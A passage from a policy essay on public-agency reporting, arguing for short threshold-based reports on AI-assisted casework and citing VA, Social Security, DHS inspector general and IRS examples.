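Agencies complain that reports take time from real work and that nobody reads them. VA's list of shortages supports the complaint. The 2025 edition, the twelfth, is about 300 pages long and makes no recommendations, and VA's health service had no comments on it. Social Security's annual report to Congress on its second reviews is a more useful model because readers can compare the number of reviews with the legal minimum.

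A short report needn't cost much, because the case system already holds most of the figures. If 10 of the invented agency's AI-assisted staff worked without AI for a day, they would finish about 30 cases instead of 120. Catching up on the other 90 would take 45 hours, or about $3,000 of staff time. Two such days a year would cost 3 percent of the $200,000 the agency spends on its measuring sample.

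Thresholds can also trigger an exemption from a hiring freeze even if no legislator has read the report. This works only if a missing report counts as a failure. The Homeland Security inspector general's report for the six months to September 2025 took nine months to reach the public, about five months longer than the law allows, partly because of government shutdowns. If a review track's figures aren't published by the due date, the agency should have to notify the legislature, as it would if the figures were bad.

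Reporting can do harm if it covers the wrong things. In July 2026 the Senate Finance Committee advanced a bill that could require the IRS to publish its wait times and backlogs, Government Executive reported. Taxpayers would benefit from knowing them, but publishing them without a measure of accuracy would encourage the agency to favour ordinary casework over unaided review.
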